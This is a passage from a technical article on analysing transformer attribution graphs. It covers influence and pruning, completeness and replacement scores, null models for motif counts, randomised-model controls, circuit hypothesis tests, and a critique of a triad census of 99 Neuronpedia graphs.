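| Texas → output | 1 | 0.10 |
| say a capital → output | 3 | 0.30 |

With the output's weight set to 1, the three features have these influences:

$$I_{\text{say Austin}} = 0.60$$
$$I_{\text{Texas}} = 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.55$$
$$I_{\text{say a capital}} = 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.45$$

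"Dallas" has an influence of 0.55, the same as "Texas", because its only route to the output is through "Texas", and "capital" has 0.45 for the same reason. The influences of these two tokens add up to 1 because every backward walk ends at one of them. Those of the three features add up to 1.60 because a walk can pass through more than one feature.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first, keeping the most influential ones that together account for up to 80% of the total influence. They then recalculate influence on the remaining graph and score each edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, $A_{ts} I_t$. If the target is an output, they use its probability instead of its influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total edge score. They chose both thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making the graph readable, and they call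 the choice arbitrary. Pruning leaves about 10 times fewer nodes but 500 times fewer edges, so the average node loses about 98% of its connections. A node's degree in the pruned graph may therefore be a poor guide to its degree in the original.

In the six-node example, "say Austin" has 37.5% of the three features' total influence, and adding "Texas" brings this to 71.9%. The published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it drops "say a capital", which would bring the total to 100%. It still drops this feature if the two tokens are ranked along with the features. The word "capital" then has no route to the output. Pruning removes three of the seven edges and one of the two feedforward loops. When influence is recalculated on the remaining four edges, the value for "Texas" rises from 0.55 to 1.00. Someone who saw only the pruned graph would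 conclude that the model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas alone.

Hanna and Ameisen describe the rule as taking the fewest top nodes that reach 80%, which would keep "say a capital". The example uses the pseudocode's version, which drops that node, to show on a small scale how any cutoff can remove nodes from a weaker route. In a graph with thousands of nodes, the two versions differ by about one node.

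Edge pruning can have a similar effect. After "say a capital" is removed, the direct edge from "Texas" to the output has 5% of the total edge score, and the other three edges have exactly 95%. A 98% threshold keeps the direct edge, but the 95% threshold in the example code for circuit-tracer from Hanna and colleagues would remove it. The graph would then be a chain with no feedforward loops, although the full graph had two.

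Real graphs usually spread a concept over several features, so pruning can weaken a route without removing it. Suppose nine features, each with an influence of 0.05, shared the role of "say a capital". The pseudocode would keep two of them, leaving the route with less than a quarter of its strength.

### Scoring what remains

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens instead of at error nodes. In terms of the backward walk, it is the probability of ending at a token:

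$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_n}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} I_n + \sum_{\text{errors}} I_n}$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged over all features and outputs $t$ in proportion to their influence:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t I_t \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} A_{ts}}{\sum_t I_t}$$

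An output is again weighted by its probability instead of its influence. To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. If "say a capital" becomes an error in the six-node graph, the replacement score falls from 1 to 0.55, because 45% of backward walks now end there. Completeness falls only to 0.79, because most of the input to the remaining nodes still comes from non-error nodes. The replacement score excludes a whole path if it contains an error, but completeness still counts the steps in that path that come from non-error nodes.

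The two scores can lead to different conclusions. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, but the completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Friedman and Song found a similar gap when they edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and traced the edited model with the original transcoder. Over 20 trials, the median replacement score on the edited prompts fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. They think the error nodes absorb what the transcoder can no longer represent. Screening graphs by completeness alone would therefore have missed most of the damage.

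Neither score shows whether a graph contains the right nodes. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) used a Dallas graph from Gemma-2-2B with 1,182 features after pruning. Their procedure grouped 458 of them into eight labelled supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-made version on Neuronpedia has only 21 features in five supernodes and scores 0.70 and 0.30. Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about 49 other states by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and 38 with the hand-made ones, despite the large difference in scores.

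In the same experiment, Birardi and Paulo succeeded for at most 6 of the 49 states when they chose features only by their influence, even with about 100 features per attempt. This is probably because much of the influence runs through features that every question of this type shares. Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences in which a model has to choose "an" because it plans to say "accountant". Features for the planned word carried only a small part of the influence, but amplifying them made the model much better at choosing "an". They similarly suspect that most of the influence passes through features that promote "a" and "an" equally.

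Influence is better for finding the features that an existing answer depends on. When Friedman and Song tried to suppress the old answer in the unedited model, the most influential features worked about as well as the ones their own method picked, or better. But when they tried to produce the new answer, their method's features raised its score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the most influential features. So influence is a reasonable way to choose which features to keep when explaining one answer, but the features that distinguish that answer from a similar one may rank low and be pruned.

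### Sign, direction and weight

Taking absolute values removes the difference between promoting something and suppressing it. If the edge from "say a capital" to the output had a weight of −3, and so lowered the score of "Austin", the influence of "say a capital" would still be 0.45. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero, which would reduce that influence to 0.21 and hide the suppression altogether. A third option is to analyse positive and negative edges as separate graphs, but any path that mixes the two then disappears from both.

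Dividing by the total input removes the overall scale, so the shares show where a feature's input came from but not how large it was. In the example, the edges from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "capital" to "say a capital" both have a share of 1.00, though their weights are 4 and 3. The second edge's share would still be 1.00 if its weight were 0.03.

Many standard tools, including common community-detection methods, take an undirected graph as input. Ignoring direction makes a chain (Dallas → Texas → say Austin) look the same as two separate causes of one effect (Texas → say Austin ← say a capital). It also creates false paths, such as one from "Dallas" to "capital" through "Texas", "say Austin" and "say a capital", although neither token affects the other. Feedforward loops can still be identified, because the original graph has no directed cycles, so any three mutually connected nodes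 must form one.

Ignoring weights makes the edge from "Texas" to the output, with a weight of 1, equal to the one from "say Austin", with a weight of 6. Counting edges is then misleading, because "say Austin" has the most influence of the three features but only one outgoing edge, while the other two have two each. Shortest paths change as well, and with them betweenness, a measure of how many shortest paths run through a node. The path with the fewest steps from "Texas" to the output is the direct edge, which carries 0.10 of its influence, while the longer path through "say Austin" carries 0.45. To use the weights, an analyst has to convert them into distances so that strong edges are short. One way is to take $-\log A_{ts}$, which makes the strongest path the shortest, in this example the one through "say Austin".

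### Thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The loosest threshold produces a graph with almost nine times as many nodes as the strictest. A node with 40 connections can exist in the larger graph but not in the smaller one, so a report of hubs means little unless it states the threshold.

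Graphs pruned with the same thresholds can still differ in size. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the 80% and 98% rules to an image-generation model that processes image and text in two streams. The median pruned graph had 310 nodes for targets in the image stream and 493 for targets in the text stream. *DifFRACT* attributes this difference to a few features holding most of the influence in the image stream, so fewer are needed to reach 80%. Language prompts may well differ in the same way. A comparison of two tasks could then find differences in density or loop counts that come only from how concentrated the influence is.

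The procedure in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed cutoff. Because an edge's weight is proportional to the activation of its source, prompts with stronger activations will tend to keep more edges. Analysts can instead choose a cutoff for each graph so that all graphs have the same density. This makes the graphs easier to compare, but it keeps weak edges in some, drops strong edges from others, and removes any real difference in density.

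### Error nodes and token positions

Error nodes have no meaning that a person could label, so it's tempting to leave them out. The node list in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, for example, includes only tokens, active features and outputs. But removing the errors before calculating shares credits their input to the remaining nodes. Suppose that "say Austin" in the six-node graph also received a weight of 4 from an error node. Its total input would be 8, and the influences would become

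$$I_{\text{Texas}} = 0.10 + \tfrac{3}{8} \times 0.60 = 0.325$$
$$I_{\text{say a capital}} = 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.60 = 0.375$$

"Say a capital" now ranks above "Texas". If the analyst deletes the error node first, the values return to 0.45 and 0.55 and the order reverses.

Keeping the error nodes causes other distortions. Each one combines everything the transcoder missed at one layer and position, so it can have edges to many later nodes and look like a hub. It also has no incoming edges, so every path through the missing part of the computation appears to begin at the error node. A practical compromise is to keep error nodes when calculating influence, leave them out when counting hubs or loops, and report the replacement score with the results.

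A feature has a separate node for each token on which it is active, so longer prompts produce larger graphs, and a feature that responds to common words can look important just because it recurs. Merging a feature's nodes into one fixes this but hides the movement of information from one token to another. It can also create paths that the original graph doesn't contain. If A affects B only at the third token, and B affects C only at the seventh, the merged graph contains a path from A through B to C.

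Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, go further and average the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before looking for features. Their graphs have one set of nodes per turn and layer, which makes long conversations manageable. The averaged features described qualities such as tone or a wrong answer more completely than ordinary features. But averaging removes whatever varies from token to token. Reconstructing the activations at single tokens from these features gave a normalised error of 1.80, compared with 0.16 for ordinary features. Guessing zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

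### Declaring the choices

With this many options, an analyst could try several and report the one that gives an interesting result. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes a remedy based on two decades of similar problems in network neuroscience, the study of brains as networks. It argues that every claim about a transformer's graph should come with a "contract" that states five things:

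- what the nodes are
- how signed or directed effects become edges
- which prompts define the graph
- which null model provides the comparison
- which behaviour the graph should predict.

The paper argues that without such a contract, claims about modularity (how cleanly a graph divides into groups) or similar properties "mainly report preprocessing choices". The null model should keep the real graph's architecture, density, degrees and layer order. Researchers should also report how much their results depend on the threshold, and test each finding on data other than the data that suggested it.

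The paper turns eight ideas from neuroscience into claims about transformers and states what would refute each one. One claim is that counts of small wiring patterns can sort fine-tuned models by how they behave. It fails if the differences disappear under a suitable null model. The paper also outlines a first study, with attention heads as nodes and the effects of patching one head on another as edges. The researchers would fix the density before calculating any statistic, then check whether the statistic predicts the results of new patching experiments. The claim fails if the statistic predicts those results no better than the number of components does.

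This last test is the most useful part of the proposal, because a pattern can be far from random and still be uninformative about the model's behaviour. However, *A Path Already Walked* reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that graph claims with a contract hold up better than those without one. The contract also needs additions for attribution graphs. It has no entry for error nodes, and a single error node reversed the order of "Texas" and "say a capital".

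## What chance alone would produce: null models

To interpret a count of loops or hubs, an analyst needs to know how many a random graph of the same size would contain. A typical pruned attribution graph might have 400 nodes and 20,000 edges. If those edges were placed between random pairs of nodes, all pointing forwards, the graph would contain about 167,000 feedforward loops. A real graph of that size with 150,000 feedforward loops would have fewer than expected by chance, so the count alone would not show that the model relied heavily on them.

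Researchers have made such comparisons since the 1930s. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes an early case in which Moreno and Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name three preferred dining partners. They drew a network of the answers, then made seven random versions by hand, with three choices per girl, to see which features of the real network were unusual.

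Computers now draw hundreds or thousands of random graphs, and the usual summary is the z-score. Chen, Matejek and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, define it as

$$z = \frac{f - \bar{f}}{\sigma}$$

where $f$ is the count in the real graph, $\bar{f}$ is the average count in the random graphs, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If a graph has 30 loops, and its random versions average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, then $z$ is 2.5. A pattern with a large positive score is a motif, and one with a large negative score is sometimes called an anti-motif.

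It's tempting to convert a z-score into a probability, but that assumes the random counts follow a bell curve, and they may not. A safer method is to count how many of the $B$ random cases reach the real value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random cases at or above the real value}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random graphs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, however large the z-score. Both values also depend on the null model, and each null model is used to test a different hypothesis.

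### Density and direction

The simplest null model keeps only the number of nodes and edges. It tests whether a graph has more loops than its density would produce. The six-node Dallas graph from the worked example has seven edges and two feedforward loops. One starts at "Texas" and the other at "say a capital", and both pass through "say Austin" to the output. Put the six nodes in a fixed order, and there are 15 pairs that an edge could join, so each pair gets an edge with probability 7/15. There are 20 ways to choose three nodes, and any three form a loop if all of them are connected. The expected number of loops is

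$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{15}\right)^3 \approx 2.03$$

Two loops is therefore almost exactly what chance would produce.

Many standard null models for directed graphs ignore the order and let edges run either way. There are then 30 possible edges, and any three nodes can form a loop in six ways, one for each order. The expected number becomes

$$120 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{30}\right)^3 \approx 1.52$$

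When the null model ignores the order of the nodes, the Dallas graph seems to have 31% more feedforward loops than expected, although the graph itself hasn't changed. If three edges join three nodes in random directions, six of the eight possible arrangements are feedforward loops and two are cycles. A null model that ignores order therefore turns a quarter of the feedforward loops into cycles, whatever the size of the graph.

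With six nodes, the z-score rises only from −0.02 to 0.24, a difference too small to matter. But with 400 nodes and 20,000 edges, a random forward graph would have a z-score of about 17 against the null that ignores order. An analyst could easily report that as a strong finding about the model.

These figures assume each edge is drawn independently, so the total number of edges varies. *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2009) defines two null models for graphs without cycles, one that fixes the number of edges and one that fixes their probability. With exactly seven edges, the expected counts are 1.54 for forward graphs and 1.03 for graphs that ignore order. The earlier figure of about two and a half loops for eight edges also assumed a fixed number of edges. Ignoring order lowers the expected count in both versions.

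### Keeping each node's connections

Fosdick and colleagues point out that real networks tend to look rich in structure compared with a null model that keeps only density. Often a few nodes have many edges, and those nodes alone can produce many loops. The configuration model accounts for these nodes by keeping every node's in-degree and out-degree, so researchers can use it to test whether the graph has more loops than its degrees would produce.

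A common way to draw from this model is to swap edges. Carstens and Horadam (2016), in *Switching edges to randomize networks*, set out the procedure for directed graphs:

1. Pick two edges at random, $x \to y$ and $u \to v$.
2. Replace them with $x \to v$ and $u \to y$.
3. If either new edge already exists, undo the swap. For graphs in which nodes can't connect to themselves, also undo any swap that creates such an edge.
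4. Repeat many times, and count the failed attempts as steps.

In the Dallas graph, a swap could replace the edges "capital → say a capital" and "Texas → say Austin" with "capital → say Austin" and "Texas → say a capital", leaving every node with the same number of incoming and outgoing edges.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Carstens and Horadam give an example with only five possible graphs, each of which should come up a fifth of the time. If the program counts only successful swaps, one graph comes up a quarter of the time and each of the other four 3/16 of the time. They also trace biased samples of undirected networks to a programming error in MFinder, a motif-finding program.

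Even a correct program must make enough swaps. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) notes that the method samples correctly only as the number of swaps approaches infinity, and Carstens and Horadam say the theoretical bounds on how many are needed are too large to be practical. An analyst can at least check that the results stop changing as the number of swaps increases.

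### Keeping the order

Ordinary swaps can also create edges that run backward. For example, swapping the targets of "Dallas → Texas" and "say Austin → output" produces "Dallas → output" and "say Austin → Texas". "Texas" and "say Austin" would then feed each other, which can't happen in an attribution graph.

Carstens (2013), in *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks*, found that comparing an acyclic graph with randomised graphs that contain cycles produces false anti-motifs. Patterns with cycles seem unusually rare, although the real graph could never have contained them. Strongly negative z-scores for cycles are therefore a warning sign that the null model allows cycles. For instance, *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a study of 99 graphs, reports such scores against a null it describes as forward-only, although a forward-only null would contain no cycles.

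One solution is to undo any swap that makes an edge run backwards. Another is to build each random graph from scratch, as Karrer and Newman (2009) do in *Random acyclic networks*. They argue that the important property of most acyclic networks is the order of the nodes, and that the absence of cycles merely follows from it.

Their algorithm deals with citations, which point back in time, but works equally well for edges that point forward. It goes through the nodes in order and connects each one's incoming edges to free outgoing edges of earlier nodes, chosen at random. "Texas" has one incoming edge, so the algorithm connects it to "Dallas" or "capital". The output comes last and is connected to the remaining outgoing edges.

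The order changes which edges are likely. If node $s$ has $k_s^{out}$ outgoing edges, node $t$ has $k_t^{in}$ incoming ones, and the graph has $m$ edges in total, the expected number of edges from $s$ to $t$ is

$$P_{s \to t} = \frac{k_s^{out}\, k_t^{in}}{m}\, f_{st}$$

In a directed random graph without an order, $f_{st}$ is 1 for every pair of nodes, so the expected number of edges from "say Austin" to the output is 1 × 3 / 7, or about 0.43. In a forward graph, the edge is certain to exist because the output is the only node after "say Austin", so $f_{st}$ is 7/3.

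Karrer and Newman compared their model with citations among 27,221 physics papers. Their prediction for $f_{st}$ matched the data closely, while a constant value of 1 did not fit at all. Much of the apparent structure in that network came from degrees and publication dates.

The algorithm can connect the same two nodes twice. This is rare in large, sparse networks, but a graph with 400 nodes and 20,000 edges fills a quarter of its possible forward pairs, so duplicates would be common. Fosdick and colleagues show that whether a null model allows duplicates, and how it counts them, can change a study's conclusions. However, in the three real acyclic networks that Carstens tested, the choice of null model did not affect which patterns counted as motifs. Carstens also offers versions of the algorithm that keep degrees and order but forbid duplicates.

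Rewiring can also break a graph into pieces. *Exploring the randomness of Directed Acyclic Networks* (2010) argues that a null model should sometimes keep the graph connected as well, because separate pieces interrupt the flow of causes. Attribution graphs with a single output avoid this problem if the null model keeps node order and degrees. Every node that had an outgoing edge still has one after rewiring, and following these edges forwards must eventually lead to the output.

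### Layers and token positions

Attribution graphs rule out more edges than a single ordering of their nodes would, because no edge can join two features in the same layer or run to an earlier token. A suitable null model has to exclude these edges too.

For graphs of attention heads, *A Path Already Walked* also proposes preserving the layer-pair density, meaning the share of possible edges between each two layers that exist. In attribution graphs, this would filter out patterns that arise only because the transcoder tends to produce long or short edges. Edge swaps can preserve this density if both sources are in the same layer and both targets are in the same layer. Comparing the graph with this null model then tests whether it has more loops than its pattern of connections between layers would produce.

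The Dallas graph is small enough to work out the results for each null model. The layered version puts the two tokens first, then "Texas" and "say a capital" together, then "say Austin", then the output.

| What the null model keeps | Average number of loops | Standard deviation | z-score of the real graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, edges in any direction | 1.52 | 2.01 | 0.24 |
| Density, forwards only | 2.03 | 1.99 | −0.02 |
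| Degrees, edges in any direction | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Degrees, forwards only | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| Layer-pair density, forwards only | 2 | 0 | undefined |

If edges can run in any direction, 26 graphs have the right degrees, excluding graphs with duplicate edges or edges from a node to itself. Only six of them keep the fixed order, and all six have exactly two loops. "Texas" and "say a capital" each have two outgoing edges, and any two later nodes they can point to are connected to each other, so each completes one loop. The number of loops therefore follows from the graph's degrees and order alone.

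The last two rows also show a drawback of strict nulls, which is that the more of the graph's structure a null keeps, the fewer patterns can stand out. If a loop count is ordinary under a null that keeps layer-pair density, it gives no evidence of organisation beyond the layers, but the loops may still matter to the language model's answer.

For weighted measures, the null model must also specify which weight each swapped edge gets. If each weight stays with its target node, the total input to every node is unchanged and the shares used to calculate influence still add up to one. If each weight stays with its source node, the shares have to be recalculated.

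None of these null models can isolate the effect of pruning if they start from the pruned graph. Selecting nodes and edges by influence could itself create hubs or loops. To test for this, an analyst would have to randomise the full graph, prune it with the same thresholds, and then count the hubs and loops.

### The dispute over motif significance

Biologists have argued over which null model to use since motif analysis became popular in the early 2000s. Critics objected that the original null model preserved each neuron's degree but ignored where the neurons were. Nearby neurons are more likely to connect, which can produce triangles even if evolution did not select for them. Layers and token positions cause the same problem in a transformer.

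Chen, Matejek and colleagues tested how much the choice of null model matters, using the wiring of a roundworm's nervous system, with 219 neurons and 2,416 connections. They compared seven null models on all 13 patterns that three connected nodes can form. The only pattern significant under all seven was a feedforward loop in which one connection ran both ways, which can't occur in an attribution graph. The ordinary feedforward loop was not significant under several nulls, although earlier work had found it enriched in the same species. Chen and colleagues suggest that motor neurons missing from their data may explain part of this.

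Chen and colleagues also point out that a small group of nodes can produce many copies of a pattern, a problem that a better null model may not solve. One 15-node pattern appears about 30,000 times in a network of yeast proteins, but all the copies lie within fewer than 30 proteins. A dense cluster and a set of proteins with no links among themselves can be combined in thousands of ways, and each combination counts as a copy. To detect such cases, they look for a small share $q$ of the nodes that contains a large share $f$ of the copies. For the feedforward loop, it took 61% of the nodes to cover 80% of the copies, so they did not consider the loop an artefact of this kind.

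Attribution graphs are prone to the same problem because several features often play the same role. Suppose five "Texas" features all feed four "say Austin" features, and all nine feed the output. This gives 20 feedforward loops, although a person would describe a single route with one shortcut. A sixth "Texas" feature with the same connections would add four more. A large transcoder that splits concepts finely could produce far more loops than a small one for the same computation. Counting the separate groups of nodes that contain the loops would help, as would recounting the loops after merging features into supernodes.

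### Randomising the model

All the nulls so far start from a finished graph, so they can't show whether the method would have produced similar patterns from a model that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that ran a similar test on brain imaging. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

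The paper argues that interpretability researchers should run their methods on randomised models as a matter of routine. It lists several ways to do this, which answer different questions:

- Replacing all the weights with random ones tests whether the architecture and the method are enough to produce the result.
- Randomising the transformer blocks but keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the result was already present in the embeddings.
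- Rotating the activations at random tests whether the result depends on the particular directions the model uses.
- Using a partly trained model tests whether the result requires the rest of the training.

For some measures of the coupling between weight matrices, the random value can even be calculated exactly.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative far more accurately than chance at every layer. But their accuracy at each layer was statistically indistinguishable from that of probes on the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were more accurate than those on the random versions. The information was largely available from the words themselves, and the random layers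 preserved it.

The same test can also support a finding. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model did better than the random blocks, by about 25 standard deviations in its final layers. Training therefore improved the predictions, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

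None of these experiments involves attribution graphs, but the paper cites a relevant 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders recover features that look interpretable even in randomly initialised transformers. If transcoders do the same, a graph full of plausible labels could come from a model with no learned mechanism.

A full test would randomise the model, train a new transcoder on it, trace the same prompts and prune the graphs with the same thresholds. Training the transcoder is the slowest step and can take hundreds of hours on a high-end chip, even for a small model. Reusing the old transcoder would save this time, but its features would no longer match the model, and error nodes would probably dominate the graph. A randomised model would also be unlikely to answer "Austin", so its graph would explain an arbitrary token. Partly trained models are a better comparison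 in this respect because they can already complete some prompts.

### Randomising the choice of circuit

A circuit can have ordinary wiring and still contain the right components. To test whether it does, researchers keep the trained model and compare the proposed circuit with randomly chosen ones. Ablation studies do a simple version of this when they compare the effect of removing the selected nodes with the effect of removing the same number of random nodes.

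Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied a set of such tests to six published circuits, all in component graphs of attention heads and, where the model has them, MLP layers. Two were synthetic, from transformers that a program had compiled to reverse a sequence or to calculate how often "x" occurs in it. The other four came from trained models:

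- Induction, which repeats a sequence that occurred earlier.
- Docstring, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- Indirect object identification, which completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- Greater-than, which completes a range of years with a later year.

Three strict tests compare a circuit with an ideal. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt. Independence requires the model's performance without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires every edge to matter. To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant edge, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed an edge from them.

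| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test did not find a violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss violations, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small, while the others come from much smaller models.

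Two other tests are more lenient and compare the published circuit directly with random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size, and drew 100 for each comparison. A circuit passes the first test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of the random circuits. All four discovered circuits passed, even against much larger random ones. The two from GPT-2 Small beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Although these two had failed all three strict tests, their components were clearly not an arbitrary selection.

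In the other test, a published circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four passed when the random circuits contained only edges from outside the published circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could contain any of the model's edges.

In the two GPT-2 Small circuits, Shi and colleagues found that removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced the removed activations with ones from a similar prompt. This makes little sense if damage measures how much of the mechanism is gone, and the effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. Comparisons between removals therefore need to use the same replacement method throughout, and preferably be repeated with a second one.

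Minimality matters most for network measures. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on how well each matched the model. A network analysis of the original circuits would count any loops or hubs that depend on those edges, even though the edges hardly affect the behaviour.

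## Small wiring patterns

The smallest patterns worth testing against a null model have three nodes, and the feedforward loop is one of them. Network scientists count such patterns with a triad census, a record of how each group of three nodes in a directed graph is connected. According to *On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks* (2016), the census began in the social sciences, where researchers used it as evidence that links between people do not form independently of each other.

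### The triad census

Two nodes can have no edge between them, an edge in one direction, or edges in both. Three nodes form three pairs, which gives 16 possible arrangements if the nodes are interchangeable. Each arrangement has a code, such as 021C. The digits give the number of two-way, one-way and unconnected pairs, in that order, and a letter distinguishes arrangements with the same digits.

An attribution graph can contain only six of the 16 three-node patterns. Of the other ten, nine include a two-way pair and one is a cycle of three one-way edges. The table lists the six possible patterns and their counts in the six-node, seven-edge Dallas graph used for the influence calculations.

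| Pattern | Code | Edges | Count in the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 003 | none | 2 |
| Single edge | 012 | A → B | 10 |
| Fan-out | 021D | A → B, A → C | 0 |
| Fan-in | 021U | A → C, B → C | 2 |
| Chain | 021C | A → B, B → C | 4 |
| Feedforward loop | 030T | A → B, B → C, A → C | 2 |

The counts add up to 20, the number of ways to choose three nodes from six. Each group of three counts once, classified by all the edges between its nodes. "Texas", "say Austin" and the output therefore count only as a loop, even though the loop contains the chain from "Texas" through "say Austin" to the output.

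### From counts to a profile

Biologists popularised three-node patterns as a way to compare unrelated networks. In *Network motifs* (2002), Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues counted the 13 connected three-node patterns in networks of genes, neurons, food webs, electronic circuits and web pages. They compared each network with randomised versions in which every node kept its in-degree and out-degree. The gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* contained 40 feedforward loops, while its randomised versions averaged 7, with a standard deviation of 3. One electronic chip had 424 feedforward loops, compared with an average of 2 in its randomised versions. In food webs, feedforward loops were rarer than expected by chance, and five of the seven webs had more chains than expected.

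Milo and colleagues counted a pattern as a motif only if it had a low p-value, exceeded its random average by more than 10%, and occurred at least four times with completely separate sets of nodes. The last requirement would limit the overcounting that near-duplicate features cause in attribution graphs.

Z-scores tend to be larger in larger networks, so they are a poor basis for comparing networks of different sizes. In 2004, Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, introduced the significance profile to deal with this. It divides each pattern's z-score by the length of the whole list of z-scores. *Multilayer Network of Language* (2015), which applies the method to networks of words and their parts, gives the formula as

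$$SP_i = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}}$$

where $j$ runs over all the patterns. If a network had only two patterns, with z-scores of 30 and −40, its profile would be 0.6 and −0.8. A smaller network with scores of 3 and −4 would have the same profile. Using such profiles, Milo and Itzkovitz's group found "superfamilies", sets of networks from different fields with very similar profiles. The drawback is that scores of 0.3 and −0.4, which are well within chance, also give 0.6 and −0.8. A profile therefore needs the original z-scores beside it.

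### Why forward graphs have only two profiles

The significance profile loses most of its content when every edge has to point forwards. Suppose the null model is the suitable one, which keeps each node's degrees and the order of the nodes. The number of two-step paths through a node is its in-degree times its out-degree, so the total is the same in every randomised graph. Each of those paths is either open, which makes it a chain, or closed by a direct edge, which makes it part of a feedforward loop. Every loop contains exactly one such path, so

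$$N_{\text{chain}} = \sum_v k_v^{in}\, k_v^{out} - N_{\text{loop}}$$

In the Dallas graph, the sum over nodes is 6 and there are 2 loops, which leaves the 4 chains in the table. The same argument works for fan-outs and fan-ins, because each loop also contains one of each and the degrees fix their totals. Rewiring can therefore add a loop only by removing one chain, one fan-out and one fan-in. All four counts vary by the same amount, and their z-scores satisfy

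$$z_{\text{chain}} = z_{\text{fan-out}} = z_{\text{fan-in}} = -z_{\text{loop}}$$

If loops have a z-score of 5, the other three patterns each have −5, so the profile over these four patterns is 0.5 for loops and −0.5 for the rest. If loops are rarer than expected by chance, all the signs reverse. These are the only two possible profiles, except when every randomised graph has the same number of loops, which makes the z-scores undefined. The remaining nine connected patterns never occur in the real graph or the randomised ones, so their z-scores are also undefined (zero divided by zero).

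A three-node census of an attribution graph thus provides only one number, the z-score of the feedforward loop, and normalising the profile leaves only its sign. Researchers who want a more detailed description need to use larger patterns, edge weights or edge signs. Of the 199 connected four-node patterns, 24 have no cycles and could occur in an attribution graph. For four-node patterns, Milo and colleagues used a stricter null model that also preserves all the three-node counts, so that a pattern doesn't stand out merely because it contains a common three-node one.

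### The census of 99 graphs

In February 2026, Michael J. Kenney applied the triad census to 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia. The graphs covered nine categories, including arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety, and had between 24 and 433 nodes and between 82 and 31,265 edges. Kenney compared each graph with 1,000 rewired versions. According to the write-up, the rewiring kept every node's in-degree and out-degree and allowed edges only from earlier to later layers.

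Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues noticed feedforward loops by eye in the Dallas graph and many others, but did not count them or compare their number with what would be expected by chance. Kenney set out to make that comparison and found more feedforward loops than expected by chance in every graph.

The results are inconsistent with the null model that the write-up describes. The table's last column shows what that null model would have to produce, given the reported score for loops.

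| Pattern | Share of graphs | Mean z-score | Forward-only null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | enriched in 100% | +25.7 | +25.7 |
| Chain | enriched in 97% | +19.8 | −25.7 |
| Five patterns with a two-way edge | depleted in 99–100% | −15 to −17 | undefined |
| Three-node cycle | depleted in 98% | not given | undefined |

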